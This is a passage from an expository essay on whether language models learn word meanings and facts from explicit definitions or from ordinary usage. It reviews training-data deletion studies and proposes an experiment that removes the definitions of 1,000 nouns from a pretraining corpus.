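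This favours the distributional account, but the method probably underestimates the effect of explicit statements. Chang and colleagues point out that a model learns common facts early, after which passages about them have little effect on the finished model. The sentence that taught a model what an owl is could therefore get a low score. Influential passages were also more likely to state the fact when models were larger or trained for longer, so explicit statements may matter more for today's much larger models.

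Other studies have found similar proportions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found documents that supported the fact in only 30–55% of cases. In their own Wikipedia model, 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both names in a fact and 66% mentioned only one.

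### Deleting only the definitions

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested the effect of removing text. For every fact that the Wikipedia model had learned, they deleted all the sentences they could find that contained both names, and many that contained just one. They then trained a new model on the rest, and its accuracy was only 3.2 points lower.

That figure understates how much changed. The first model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the second got 261 of these, or 40%, wrong. The second also got about 160 facts right that the first had missed, in some cases because the deletions had removed a competing wrong answer. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Still, the second model got about 60% of the facts the first had known right, even though nearly every sentence that could have stated them had been removed from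 its training text.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Persian text in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They removed sentences that contained both halves of any of 500 facts, which made up 0.61% of the text, but found that a model still learned the facts from what remained. They therefore also tried removing every sentence about the subject of any of these facts. As a control, they removed a similar amount of text at random but kept all the sentences about the facts.

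These experiments deleted definitions and ordinary uses together, and most of their facts concern particular people and places. No study seems to have removed only definitional sentences from a pretraining corpus. One could train a model of about 1 billion parameters on a corpus without the definitions of 1,000 nouns, chosen at random from a list of 2,000. The corpus would still define the other 1,000, so the model could learn how definitions work, and the general quality of the text would barely change.

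A language model could find the sentences to delete by checking every sentence that contains one of the nouns, and people could check a sample to estimate how many it missed. The researchers would then train models on several versions of the text:

| Version | Change to the text about the 1,000 nouns |
|---|---|
| Complete | None |
| No explicit statements | Delete every sentence that defines the noun or names its category |
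| Control | Delete equally many other sentences that contain the noun |
| Attributes kept | Change "An owl is a bird of prey that hunts at night" to "Owls hunt at night" |
| Statements only | Delete the ordinary sentences and keep the explicit statements |

The questions shouldn't resemble a textbook. The researchers could use property induction, for example from hawks to owls. They could also ask directly whether an owl is a bird, since a model might keep the group but lose its name. With 1,000 nouns in each group and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be

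√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

so a difference of five points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary between runs.

If deleting explicit statements did no more harm than the control, that would count against the definitional hypothesis, at least for words that also have plenty of ordinary uses. If it did much more harm, the version that keeps the attributes would help explain why. If a model trained on that version did well, it would have been relying on the attributes that definitions list, and if it did badly, it would have needed the category name.
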